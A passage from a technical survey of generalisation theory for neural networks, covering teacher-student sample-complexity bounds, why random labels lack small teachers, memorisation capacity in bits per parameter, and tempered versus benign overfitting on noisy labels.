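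The effect disappears if each program appears only once among the parameter settings. Suppose the student's parameters must be a valid program of at most 1,000 bits that ends at its first marker, and all such programs are equally likely under the prior. If no two programs compute the same function, the prior over functions is also uniform, so the 20-bit teacher has the same probability as each of the long programs, which vastly outnumber the short ones. With an eight-bit marker, the bound for Guess and Check goes back up to about 14,000 examples. The programs and the teacher are the same as before and the prior over parameters is still uniform, so the only change is the removal of the ignored bits.

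The bound therefore depends on how a network turns parameters into functions. A uniform prior over a neural network's parameters favours functions that narrow networks can represent, which helps if the labels come from such a function.

Explicit rules for choosing a network also have drawbacks. Searching for the narrowest network that fits would need only about as many examples as the teacher's size requires. Minimising the number of non-zero weights also gives a bound that does not depend on the student's size, but the bound has to account for which weights are non-zero, which multiplies it by a logarithmic factor. Random drawing can therefore have the better guarantee when the student is not too wide. Bounds based on the size of the weights can also be independent of the student's width, but they grow exponentially with depth.

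### Continuous weights

The discrete bound gets worse as the weights get more precise. With 32-bit parameters, the scaled student in the worked example would need about 2.3 million examples, eight times as many as with four bits. The extra digits should make little difference to the labels, but the count only includes students that match the teacher's parameters exactly. If weights can be any real numbers, the chance of an exact match is zero. This can be fixed by also counting students that are close to the teacher.

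Buzaglo and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. They used the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Their theorem requires a margin, meaning that every training input is at an angle of at least α from every boundary where one of the teacher's hidden neurons changes sign. A student neuron whose weights point within α of a teacher neuron's weights then has the same sign as that neuron on every training input.

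In d₀ dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is that close with probability of roughly (sin α)^d₀. Copying the d*₁ hidden neurons therefore contributes about

d*₁d₀ ln(1/sin α)

to the bound. This has the same form as in the discrete case, with 1/sin α in place of Q. A larger margin β at the output limits how much the spare neurons and the remaining small differences can matter. For Gaussian inputs, however, Buzaglo and colleagues found margins close to the computer's numerical precision, which makes the continuous bound no better than the discrete one.

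In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a theorem for ReLU networks of any depth that does not require a margin. The theorem covers labels that are real numbers or lists of real numbers, and Madhow and Wang also derived similar rates for classification. The student has width W and depth D, the teacher has a smaller width w and a depth d of at most D, and all their weights lie between −M and M. A network fits if its output is within a tolerance τ of the label on every training example. Its error is the probability that its output differs from the label by more than τ on a new example.

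The proof compares two volumes in the space of parameters. A setting with an error above t fits n examples with probability at most e^(−tn). If V is the volume of all settings, the bad ones that fit therefore have an average volume of at most Ve^(−tn). Let v be the volume of the settings that imitate the teacher closely enough to fit. If we draw uniformly from all the settings that fit, the probability of a bad one is at most

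(V/v) · e^(−tn).

This is at most δ when n ≥ (ln(V/v) + ln(1/δ))/t. For discrete weights, v/V corresponds to p̃, so the argument gives the Guess and Check bound with ln(1/δ) instead of 3 ln(2/δ).

What remains is to show that v is not too small. Madhow and Wang construct a set of students that they call deep lifts of the teacher. In each layer, w neurons imitate the teacher and the other W − w are spare:

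- Weights between imitating neurons, and their biases, may vary in a short interval around the teacher's values.
- Weights from imitating neurons to spare ones are close to zero, and the spare neurons' biases are close to −M. Their weighted sums plus biases are therefore negative, and ReLU turns them into exactly zero.
- Weights out of spare neurons can be anything from −M to M, because they only multiply zeros.

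If the student is deeper than the teacher, the extra layers pass the signal on unchanged, which is possible because ReLU outputs are never negative. Every weight in the construction can vary within an interval, so the set has positive volume.

Up to logarithmic factors and factors for the number of inputs and outputs, the resulting error is at most of order

wdWD / n.

About wWD weights have to lie in short intervals. A small change in an early weight can grow by a factor of up to Mw in each later layer, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with the teacher's depth, which becomes the factor d when we take the logarithm. Some deep teachers are much less sensitive to such changes, and for them the factor can be logarithmic. The student's extra layers do less harm because passing a signal on unchanged doesn't amplify errors.

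The bound still depends on the student's width and depth. The student has roughly W²D weights, so the bound improves on one based on the number of parameters only if wd is much smaller than W. In a network with the widths of the worked example, with weights and inputs between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the construction restricts 112,010 of the 1.1 million weights. The detailed version of the bound then requires about 21 million examples for an error of 5%. Most of this requirement comes from switching off the spare neurons, because all their incoming weights from the 100 inputs must be small. The theorem shows how the error scales, but it would not explain good performance on a few hundred thousand examples.

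An advantage of the theorem is that the teacher doesn't have to match the true function exactly. It only has to be within τ/2 of it on all inputs that can occur. Known results about how well small networks approximate various functions therefore become guarantees about generalisation. For a function of p inputs with smoothness β, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, the error is at most of order

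WDτ^(−p/β) / n,

again up to logarithmic factors. For ten inputs and β = 2, halving the tolerance multiplies the required number of examples by 32. For 100 inputs, it multiplies the number by about 10¹⁵, so smoothness alone is not enough when there are many inputs. The guarantee holds for every teacher that satisfies the assumptions, which means that the best one determines the rate even if nobody knows what it is. Madhow and Wang also extend the result to training sets in which some of the labels are corrupted.

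All these bounds for nonlinear networks become infinite as the student's width grows without limit. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead starts with a Bayesian network of infinite width and proves that solutions with low posterior entropy can be compressed into networks of polynomial width. This condition is on the learned solution, whereas Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow teacher exists.

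### When the error becomes exactly zero

The guarantees so far allow a small error for any finite number of examples. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that under different assumptions the error of a randomly drawn interpolator becomes exactly zero. The labels are noiseless real numbers, and an interpolator must reproduce each one exactly.

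Let P be the number of the student's parameters. The settings that reproduce the teacher on every input form a set of some dimension E, which is the number of directions in which one can move while staying in the set. The theorem states that the error is zero with probability 1 once

n ≥ P − E + 1.

Each example gives an equation that the parameters must satisfy. A wrong setting gives a different output from the teacher on some input and, for the functions in the theorem, on almost every input. The set of wrong settings that still fit therefore almost surely loses at least one dimension with each new random input, and after n examples its dimension is at most P − n. The set of settings that match the teacher everywhere keeps its dimension E, because its members fit every example. When P − n is less than E, a random draw from all the interpolators has probability zero of landing on a wrong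 setting, just as a random point in a plane has probability zero of landing on a given line. This holds even though there may be infinitely many wrong settings left.

Suppose the teacher is y = 6x and the student computes abx with two parameters. The pairs with ab = 6 form a curve, so E = 1 and the theorem requires two examples. If the student computes abcx instead, P rises to 3, but the solutions of abc = 6 form a surface, so E rises to 2 and the theorem still requires two examples. In both cases, one example is actually enough if x is not zero. The extra parameter is redundant, so it doesn't make learning harder.

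These students are small cases of deep linear networks, which have no activation function between layers. For such networks, Yoshida and colleagues proved that the threshold is at most the teacher's number of parameters plus one, however large the student is. For nonlinear networks, their bound still contains the student's widths:

n ≥ Σₗ d*ₗ(dₗ₋₁ + 1) + 1.

The sum is the same as for plain networks with discrete weights, since both proofs copy the teacher and make the copies ignore the spare neurons. With the widths of the worked example, the threshold for zero error is 12,022 examples, or about one for each of the 12,021 parameters. The discrete theorem requires about 55 examples per parameter to get an error of 5%.

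The difference comes mainly from the labels. As with the token perceptron, an exact numerical label gives an equation the parameters must satisfy, while a class label only narrows their possible values.

In practice, training stops at a small error instead of an exact fit. Yoshida and colleagues therefore also considered parameters drawn from within a small distance r of those that fit the examples exactly. If the student's output changes by at most q times the change in its parameters, the error is at most (qr)² with probability 1 − O(r), given the same number of examples. The constant hidden in O(r) may be large, so the result doesn't specify how small r must be.

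They also tried to estimate the threshold for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. To estimate E, they trained it 30,000 times on the full training set and measured the dimension of the set of solutions. Networks trained on smaller samples had low test losses once the sample size passed the estimated threshold. This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because test losses would also have been low above a threshold that was estimated too high.

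### What each theorem assumes

The table lists the assumptions of the main theorems. All of them also require i.i.d. examples and noiseless labels.

| | Buzaglo and colleagues | Madhow and Wang | Yoshida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two classes | Real numbers | Real numbers |
| Teacher | Narrower than the student, with the same depth and parameter levels | Narrower and no deeper, within τ/2 of the true function | Any analytic function that some student setting reproduces exactly |
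| Student's parameters | Q levels, including zero | Any real numbers from −M to M | Real numbers in a bounded region |
| Activation function | Any with σ(0) = 0 (needed for scaled neurons) | ReLU | Analytic, such as tanh or sigmoid |
| Inputs | Any distribution | Any distribution on a bounded region | A distribution with a density |
| Fit | All labels correct | All outputs within τ | All outputs exact |
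| Result | Error at most ε | Error of order wdWD/n | Error exactly zero |

The proofs depend on the activation function. Two different analytic functions, meaning functions that a power series describes around every point, can't agree on a whole region of inputs, so a new example almost surely rules out a wrong network with an analytic activation. Different ReLU networks can agree on a region, so a wrong one can fit many examples. But the deep lifts rely on ReLU to make spare neurons output exactly zero, which tanh would not do if their inputs varied.

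The theorems also share an unusual learning rule, which picks a network at random from those that fit the training data. Madhow and Wang call this the "dumbest possible" rule. The theorems do not cover SGD, which could in principle favour the rare networks that fit the data but generalise badly. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that, once there are enough examples, the share of these networks shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. A training algorithm would therefore need a strong bias towards such networks to generalise badly on a narrow teacher's labels.

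## Why random labels have no small teacher

The guarantee for small teachers weakens as p̃ falls, where p̃ is the probability that a network drawn from the prior computes the same function as the teacher. For labels chosen by coin flip, p̃ is typically so low that the guaranteed error is worse than guessing. This holds for every architecture and every prior chosen independently of the labels.

### The chance of fitting coin flips

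Take n distinct inputs, two classes and any prior. A network drawn from the prior produces exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of these inputs. Let p(y) be the probability that it produces the labelling y. These probabilities add up to 1, so their average over all labellings is

(1/2ⁿ) Σ p(y) = 2⁻ⁿ.

Fair coin flips make all labellings equally likely, so 2⁻ⁿ is also the average chance that a network drawn from the prior fits n random labels. A prior can make some labellings more likely only by making others less likely. In the three-bit example with five labelled inputs, a uniform prior over all 256 functions gives each labelling a chance of 1/32. A uniform prior over the six functions that copy or negate one bit gives six labellings a chance of 1/6 and the other 26 no chance, but the average is still 1/32.

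The guarantee depends on the logarithm of the probability. Because −ln is a convex function, the average of −ln p(y) over all labellings is at least −ln of the average probability, which is n ln 2. For nearly every labelling, −ln p(y) is itself close to n ln 2 or above it. At most 2^(n−20) labellings can have a probability of 2^(20−n) or more, so the chance that random labels are among them is at most about one in a million.

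Suppose now that the labels come from a fixed table of coin flips, so that a teacher exists. A teacher-equivalent network fits every training set, which means that p̃ is at most p(y). On average, the error that the Guess and Check theorem can guarantee is therefore at least

(−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)) / n > ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Guessing by coin flip does better, with an error of 0.5. More examples don't help, because −ln p̃ has to grow with n. With a million random labels, −ln p̃ averages at least 693,000, whereas for the narrow teacher in the worked example it was at most 14,173 for any number of examples.

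If each new example is labelled by a fresh coin flip, no teacher exists and the theorem does not apply. PAC-Bayes bounds still apply, because they depend on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior rather than on a teacher. The posterior of Guess and Check is the prior restricted to the networks that fit the training labels and scaled up by 1/p(y), so the divergence is exactly −ln p(y), as Buzaglo and colleagues note. For random labels, this divergence also averages at least n ln 2.

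The 0.69 figure is above chance only because the finite-class theorem replaces (1 − ε)ⁿ with the simpler e^(−εn). Without that step, the proof requires (1 − ε)ⁿ to be smaller than 2⁻ⁿ, so ε must be above 1/2. With ten classes, the average probability of a fit is 10⁻ⁿ, so ε must be above 0.9. Every predictor has these error rates on random labels.

### Size in bits

We can restate the argument in terms of description length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the link between codes and probabilities. In a prefix code, the description lengths ℓ satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1 (Kraft's inequality), so assigning each network probability 2^(−ℓ) defines a prior. Conversely, any prior over a countable set of networks yields a code in which a network with probability 2^(−k) has a description of about k bits. A network that fits n coin flips therefore almost always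 needs a description of about n bits. There are too few descriptions of at most n − 20 bits to cover more than about one labelling in a million.

The narrow teacher in the worked example had 1,152 parameters of four bits each, or 4,608 bits. Networks of that size can produce at most 2^4608 labellings of a training set. If the set has 5,000 random labels, the chance that any of these networks fits them is below 1 in 10¹¹⁸.

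A CIFAR-10 label picks one of ten classes, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so random labels for the 50,000 training images take about 166,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how much shorter a description of the real labels can be. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the images, and Alice has to send Bob the labels. She sends the first few uncompressed. Both then train the same network on them in the same way and use its predictions to encode the next batch. A label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat. Alice never sends any weights, because Bob can reproduce the training himself.

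The real CIFAR-10 labels took 45,300 bits to encode by this method. The real MNIST labels took 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for random ones. No method can shorten random labels on average. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels with a different method, which penalises information in the weights. The code length settled at that of uniform guessing, and the weights held no information.

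Yang and colleagues studied how much of such a code describes the network. They defined the regret as the length of the code minus the length needed to encode the labels if Alice and Bob had the final network from the start. They proved that if this network almost interpolates, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its parameters, in a code matched to the networks that the training algorithm tends to produce. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret correlated with the generalisation gap at above 0.9.

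A description of 45,300 bits is shorter than random labels allow, but not very short for 50,000 examples. If a network that fits the examples had a description of this length in a code fixed beforehand, the sharper form of the finite-class argument would guarantee an error of at most about 47%. This is well below the 90% error of random guessing, but far above the 6.7% test error of Blier and Ollivier's network.

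### Why the number of parameters can mislead

A narrow teacher has a short description because it has few parameters and each takes one of only Q values. If parameters can have unlimited precision, a function with few of them can still need a long description. The functions sin(θx), which have a single parameter and infinite VC dimension, are an extreme case. For the inputs 2π, 4π, 8π and so on, θ can store any list of labels, followed by a 1, as its binary digits after the point. Multiplying θ by the j-th input gives π times a number whose whole part, in binary, ends in the j-th label. The sine is negative when the whole part is odd, so if negative values mean class 1, every input gets its label. For the labels 1, 0, 1, θ is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. The sines of 1.375π, 2.75π and 5.5π are then negative, positive and negative.

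A network with one hidden layer can also fit any labels, by placing the inputs along a line and using about one neuron for each input, but this takes many more parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that 2n + d weights are enough for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network uses d weights to compute an input's position on the line, plus a threshold and an output weight for each of n ReLU neurons. For CIFAR-10, this comes to about 103,000 weights, whereas the networks in their experiments had 1.2 to 1.7 million. Since the 50,000 thresholds must all differ, some need at least 16 binary digits.

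Far fewer parameters are enough if each one holds many bits. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, fitted n labels with about √n parameters in three stages:

1. The network turns each input into a position on a line, with the positions at least 2 apart.
2. It finds which of about √n intervals contains the position. Each interval has two long integers, one listing the positions of its training inputs and the other listing their labels.
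3. It reads the two integers a few bits at a time, compares each listed position with the input's, and outputs the label that goes with the match.

The integers have about √n bits each, so the total is still about n bits. The construction requires a minimum distance between inputs. If inputs can be arbitrarily close together, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to n.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, came close to the minimum number of bits. Their network has 14 layers, takes binary inputs and has weights of 0 or 1. If n₁ of the n labels are 1, the leading term in the number of weights is

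log₂ (n choose n₁),

which is the number of bits needed to specify which inputs get the label 1. It is close to n for coin flips and about 0.47n if only a tenth of the labels are 1. They used a generator that expands a short string into a complete table of labels, and proved that some string yields a table with the right label for every training input. The network stores this string and computes whichever entry the input asks for. The remaining terms include one of order d² log n for inputs of d bits, so the result is only close to optimal when n is much larger than that.

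The table compares the constructions for n random binary labels. It omits constants and logarithmic factors from Vardi and colleagues' construction, and lower-order terms from Harel and colleagues'.

| Construction | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| sin(θx) | 1 | n + 1 |
| Vardi and colleagues | √n | √n |
| Harel and colleagues | n | 1 for each weight |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2n + d | at least log₂ n for some thresholds |

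Vardi and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. Writing down a ReLU network with W parameters of B bits each, including which neurons each weight connects, takes on the order of WB + W log W bits, so its VC dimension is at most of that order. Even with unlimited precision, the VC dimension is at most of order W², so a ReLU network cannot memorise n labels with far fewer than √n parameters. The sine function can memorise them with far fewer because it oscillates infinitely often.

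### How many bits trained networks store

Vardi and colleagues left open whether ordinary training can find networks that memorise far more examples than they have parameters. Researchers have since measured how much transformers, the type of network behind most language models, store.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 · 11 = 704 bits. To measure how much of a string a network had memorised, they calculated the string's code length under the network's predictions and subtracted it from 704. As the dataset grew, the total memorised across all strings rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they took as the network's capacity. A network with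 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Training evidently makes little use of the extra digits, unlike the constructions that encode long lists of labels in them. Similarly, a perceptron can fit two random labels, or two bits, per continuous weight, although each weight could in principle have any number of digits. The averages of 3.51 and 3.83 bits are lower bounds on capacity, since gradient descent may not find the best parameters.

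Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a lower capacity, about 0.785 bits per parameter, in small transformers trained to memorise one random label for each short input. The number of passes through the data needed to memorise the labels depended mainly on f, the fraction of capacity they filled, and was about 12 · e^(11.1f). This is about 37 passes at f = 0.1 and 3,100 at f = 0.5. A larger network memorises the same labels in fewer passes because they fill a smaller fraction of its capacity.

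*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) estimated that transformers can memorise 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter when trained on random 100-bit sequences. It counted a sequence as fully memorised once the network predicted 90% of its bits, which may overstate how much the network had stored. Training also made the networks faster at memorising new sequences. When all the sequences were replaced with new random ones, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer networks learned some new sequences after seeing them once. Comparing and recombining parts of the networks suggested that the attention layers had learned a reusable way to identify sequences, while the other layers stored the sequences.

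The range from 0.5 to 3.8 bits probably reflects differences in the tasks, the training and how memorising was defined. If image classifiers store information at similar rates, even the lowest figure would explain how the 2016 networks could fit random labels. At 0.5 bits per parameter, the smallest of the CIFAR-10 networks could hold about 600,000 bits, more than three times what the labels contain.

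One recent result seems to conflict with the counting argument. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and searched for the smallest network that memorised them all. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, and the number of parameters in the network's layers grew as the square of that logarithm. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, 4,617 layer parameters were enough. But those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits per layer parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold.

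Most of the information must therefore be elsewhere. The network also has an embedding table, which stores a list of trainable numbers for each entity and held 99% of the network's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets. They also showed that the apparent scaling depends on training. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had done, the required number of layer parameters grew faster than the number of facts.

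### Small in which language?

The length of a description in bits depends on the language. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that one can always replace an encoding that makes a hypothesis short with one that makes it long. They use this point to question explanations of generalisation that appeal to simplicity.

Even a random table can have a short description in a suitable language. Suppose someone flips a million coins to fill a table of labels, then designs a code in which "0" stands for that table and all other descriptions start with "1". The table now has a one-bit description, and every other description is only one bit longer. An architecture with the table built in could also make its description short. A learner that used this code would predict the table's unseen entries correctly after a few examples. The counting argument still holds, because the designer chose the code after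 seeing the labels. The code would not help with a new table filled by fresh flips.

The shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter, because a program in one language can run in the other if an interpreter comes with it. This difference is negligible for very long descriptions, but it can matter for a small teacher.

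For neural networks, the architecture and the prior together act as the language. In the worked example, copying the same teacher took 20,448 bits in the scaled student and 48,084 in the plain one. The number of bits also depends on the precision of the weights, and Yang and colleagues point out that any code for a network's weights requires choosing a precision.

Rearranging the inputs can also affect whether a small teacher exists. In one test, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. For a fully connected student with a uniform prior, this doesn't change p̃, because shuffling the first-layer weights to match turns each copy of the old teacher into a copy of the new one. But a convolutional student applies small filters to neighbouring pixels, and the shuffle scatters those pixels across the image. A teacher with a few such filters will generally have no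 equally small counterpart for the shuffled images, even though the shuffled pixels contain just as much information about the labels.

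## Labels that are partly random

A teacher whose labels are sometimes wrong falls between a perfect teacher and pure coin flips. Suppose each of a teacher's labels is flipped with probability ε*, where ε* is below 1/2. The teacher then has a population error of ε*. If the flips are independent of the inputs, no predictor can do better, so realisability fails. A network that fits a sample with even one flipped label can't be equivalent to the teacher.

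One solution is to allow some training errors. The version of Guess and Check that does this gets close to ε*, but someone has to specify how many errors to accept. In practice, people often train large networks until they fit every label, including the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found that these networks still predict better than chance unless all the labels are random.

### Three kinds of overfitting

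*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the error they approach as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit.

| Type | Classification with K equally common classes | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible error | The lowest possible squared error |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible error but below 1 − 1/K | Above the lowest possible error but finite |
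| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing | Infinite |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered. With enough data, the teacher would almost always give a new input and its nearest neighbour the same label. But the neighbour's recorded label is wrong with probability ε*, so the rule's prediction differs from the teacher's label on a fraction ε* of new inputs. In regression with one input variable, joining the data points with straight lines is also tempered, while fitting a high-degree polynomial through all of them is catastrophic.

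Mallinar and colleagues trained a large convolutional network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipped some of the training labels, and measured the error on clean test labels. As the training set grew, the error settled above zero, at a level that rose with the flip rate. In their classification experiments, this relationship approached a straight line with slope one, so flipping 10% of the training labels produced an error of about 10% on clean test labels, as with the nearest-neighbour rule.

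Stopping training early mostly avoided the damage from fitting noisy labels. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training stopped before they fit the flipped labels approached zero test error as the training set grew, while networks trained to a perfect fit did not. In a regression task where the true function was constant, an MLP nearly reached the lowest possible test error early in training. Its test error rose once its training error fell below the noise level, because any further improvement on the training set had to come from fitting noise. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of at most moderate size, and they leave open whether networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

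### What it takes to memorise the flips

A predictor can fit a noisy sample by combining the teacher with a second function that outputs 1 on training inputs with flipped labels and 0 on the rest. The exclusive or (XOR) of the two outputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, then matches every training label. The population error depends on the second function's outputs on new inputs.

A predictor can fit partly random labels by combining the teacher with a list of the inputs whose labels were flipped. Almost no new input is on the list, so the predictor does as well as the teacher on new inputs, and its overfitting is benign. But the list takes about 10 million bits to store if there are a million examples, each input is 100 bits long and 10% of the labels are flipped.

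A much shorter description stores only which of the N labels are flipped, which takes about N · H(ε*) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the binary entropy. At ε* = 0.1, this is about 469,000 bits for a million examples. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, proved that a program of nearly this length is enough. Like the memorising network of Harel and colleagues, the program stores a short string, or seed, that a generator expands into a table. Here the table looks random, and a fraction ε* of its entries are 1s. With slightly more than 2^(N·H(ε*)) possible seeds, at least one table should match all the flips in the sample. On new inputs, the table still outputs 1 a fraction ε* of the time, so it makes some of the teacher's correct answers wrong. The shortest interpolator therefore predicts worse than the longer one with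 the list.

### The two limits

This behaviour extends beyond the generator. Manoj and Srebro used information theory to prove that every interpolator of about this length behaves the same way if the label flips are independent of the inputs, and a counting argument shows why.

Take a function that disagrees with the teacher on a fraction q of all inputs. To fit the sample, it must disagree on exactly the flipped examples. If a fraction ε* of the N labels are wrong, a function chosen in advance does this with probability

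q^(ε*N) · (1 − q)^((1−ε*)N) = 2^(−N[H(ε*) + D]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between coins with biases ε* and q. It is zero only if q = ε*. There are about 2^(N·H(ε*)) functions with descriptions of N · H(ε*) bits, so the expected number that fit with a given q is at most about 2^(−N·D). For large N, this is negligible unless q is close to ε*.

An interpolator of this length therefore disagrees with the teacher on about a fraction ε* of new inputs. It is wrong about a noisy new label if either the interpolator or the label differs from the teacher, but not both. Its population error approaches

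ε*(1 − ε*) + (1 − ε*)ε* = 2ε*(1 − ε*).

If the flips can depend on the inputs, for example because some kinds of image are easier to mislabel, the calculation of the first probability fails. But a function with population error L still fits N independent examples with probability (1 − L)^N. Multiplying by 2^(N·H(ε*)) gives a negligible number unless L is at most about

1 − 2^(−H(ε*)).

| Flip rate ε*, which is also the teacher's error | Limit for independent flips | Upper bound for arbitrary flips |
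|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the labels are coin flips and both formulas give chance-level error. With independent flips, the error is never more than twice the teacher's. If the error is measured against clean labels instead, it equals the flip rate, so a flip rate of 0.1 gives an error of 0.1. The theory therefore predicts a straight line with slope one, like the one Mallinar and colleagues observed.

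The middle column is an exact limit, but the right-hand column is only an upper bound. Manoj and Srebro do not know whether the shortest program can ever do worse than 2ε*(1 − ε*), but it can do better. If labels are wrong a quarter of the time on 40% of inputs and never on the rest, the overall flip rate is 0.1, but the error approaches 0.15 instead of the 0.18 given by the formula. If labels are coin flips on 20% of inputs and correct on the rest, the error approaches 0.1, the lowest possible, because no predictor can do better or worse than chance on the noisy inputs.

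A rule that balances training error against program length approaches the teacher's error. Requiring a perfect fit leads to higher error, but the predictor still does better than chance as long as the flip rate is below 1/2.

### Smallest and typical networks

Manoj and Srebro could not extend their proof to the smallest network that fits. Their program finds its generator by searching through all possible functions, which takes doubly exponential time, so no small network could do the same. They pointed out that a generator with an efficient algorithm would solve the problem. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) instead proved a guarantee for the network with the shortest description when a short program produced the labels, and extended it to noisy data.

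Harel and colleagues built such a generator into their 14-layer memorising network, which has binary weights. To fit a noisy sample, they run the teacher and the memorising network side by side and set all the weights between them to zero. Two more layers compute the XOR. One neuron outputs 1 unless both networks output 0, another outputs 1 unless both output 1, and the final neuron outputs 1 when both of these do. The combined network has about

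N · H(ε*) + the teacher's weights

plus terms that grow more slowly than N.

The smallest interpolator of a given depth can't have more weights than this network. Since each weight is one bit, the two limits apply to it for large N.

Harel and colleagues also proved the same limits for a typical interpolator, meaning one drawn at random from all the students that fit. The combined network now takes the teacher's place in the argument for noiseless labels. Counting the students that contain a copy of it, with the spare neurons switched off as before, shows that a random student fits the sample with probability at least about

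2^(−N·H(ε*) − c),

where c is roughly the number of neurons times the logarithm of the largest width. If c is small compared with N, a random draw finds an interpolator about as soon as a search through all descriptions of N · H(ε*) bits would, and the same counting applies. The student can have far more weights than there are examples, but not more neurons.

Both theorems require the training set size, N, to be large. N must be much larger than d² log d, where d is the number of input bits, because the memorising network needs about that many extra weights to process the inputs. N must also be much larger than the fourth power of the number of neurons in the teacher, which is about 194,000 for the 21-neuron teacher in the worked example.

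N also has an upper limit, because no function fits if the same input appears twice with different labels. To make this unlikely, N must be much smaller than 1/√P, where P is the probability of the most common input. For d equally likely bits, this means much smaller than 2^(d/2). With 100 bits, N can range between about 66,000 and 10¹⁵, but with 30 bits the range is only about 4,400 to 33,000, which leaves little room for N to be far from both limits.

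For typical interpolators, the proof also requires at least 16 layers and widths of more than N^(3/4) neurons. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, 14 layers of this width have fewer than N/100 neurons in total only if N is above about 4 trillion. Deeper networks could be narrower, but the theorem describes a limit far from practical sample sizes.

The bounds get worse as the weights become more precise. If each weight has Q possible values, the bound for arbitrary flips becomes 1 − Q^(−H(ε*)), because the construction still uses only one bit of each weight while the count of possible networks includes every bit. With 16 values, the bound is about 20% at a flip rate of 1%, and above a flip rate of about 4% it is no better than chance. A more efficient memorising network could improve the bound.

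### Labels that an adversary corrupts

Madhow and Wang extended their theorem on networks with continuous weights to corrupted labels. An adversary sees all n training inputs and changes the labels of up to m of them, each by at most a fixed amount. The randomly drawn network must fit the corrupted labels too, but its error still measures disagreement with the clean labels of new inputs.

The proof requires a small network that fits every training example, so Madhow and Wang add a memorising gadget to the teacher. The gadget uses only the first coordinate of the input. For each corrupted example, four ReLU neurons form a narrow trapezoidal bump around that example's first coordinate, and the bump's height corrects the label. Each layer contains about m/D of the bumps, where D is the student's depth. For a single output and one corruption per layer, the gadget adds eight neurons to each layer.

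The bumps must be narrow enough that no other training input falls within one. If the first coordinate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a thousand examples and a failure probability of 1% require bumps with flat tops about 3 billionths wide. Such steep bumps need enormous weights, but the bound depends on the largest allowed weight only through its logarithm. The theorem also requires the first coordinate to have a bounded density, because the bumps could not separate inputs with the same first coordinate.

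A random interpolator need not contain anything like these bumps. They only show that a small network can fit the corrupted sample, which means that a large volume of student parameters fits it too. A network with an error above t on clean labels has to match at least n − m clean examples, so the probability that it fits is at most about

(n choose m) · e^(−t(n−m)).

Comparing the two volumes, as in the noiseless case, gives an error of at most order

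W(wD + m)d / n,

up to logarithmic factors, where W is the student's width and w and d are the teacher's width and depth. Corruption adds the term Wmd/n. If m grows more slowly than n, the error still approaches zero, even though the network fits every corrupted label.

If the adversary corrupts a fixed fraction ε of the labels, the bound levels off at about Wε for a shallow teacher. Madhow and Wang compare this to tempered overfitting, but the bound is much weaker than the limits for binary networks. It gives no guarantee for a student with 1,000 neurons per layer unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The result also holds only over a range of sample sizes, because the logarithmic factors eventually make the bound grow with n. However, it covers real-valued labels, continuous weights and corruptions that depend on the inputs.

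### When noise does no harm

A linear regression model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus noise. If there are more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest one. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this vector predicts well.

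The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal components. After removing the first k, two measures of how many directions remain are

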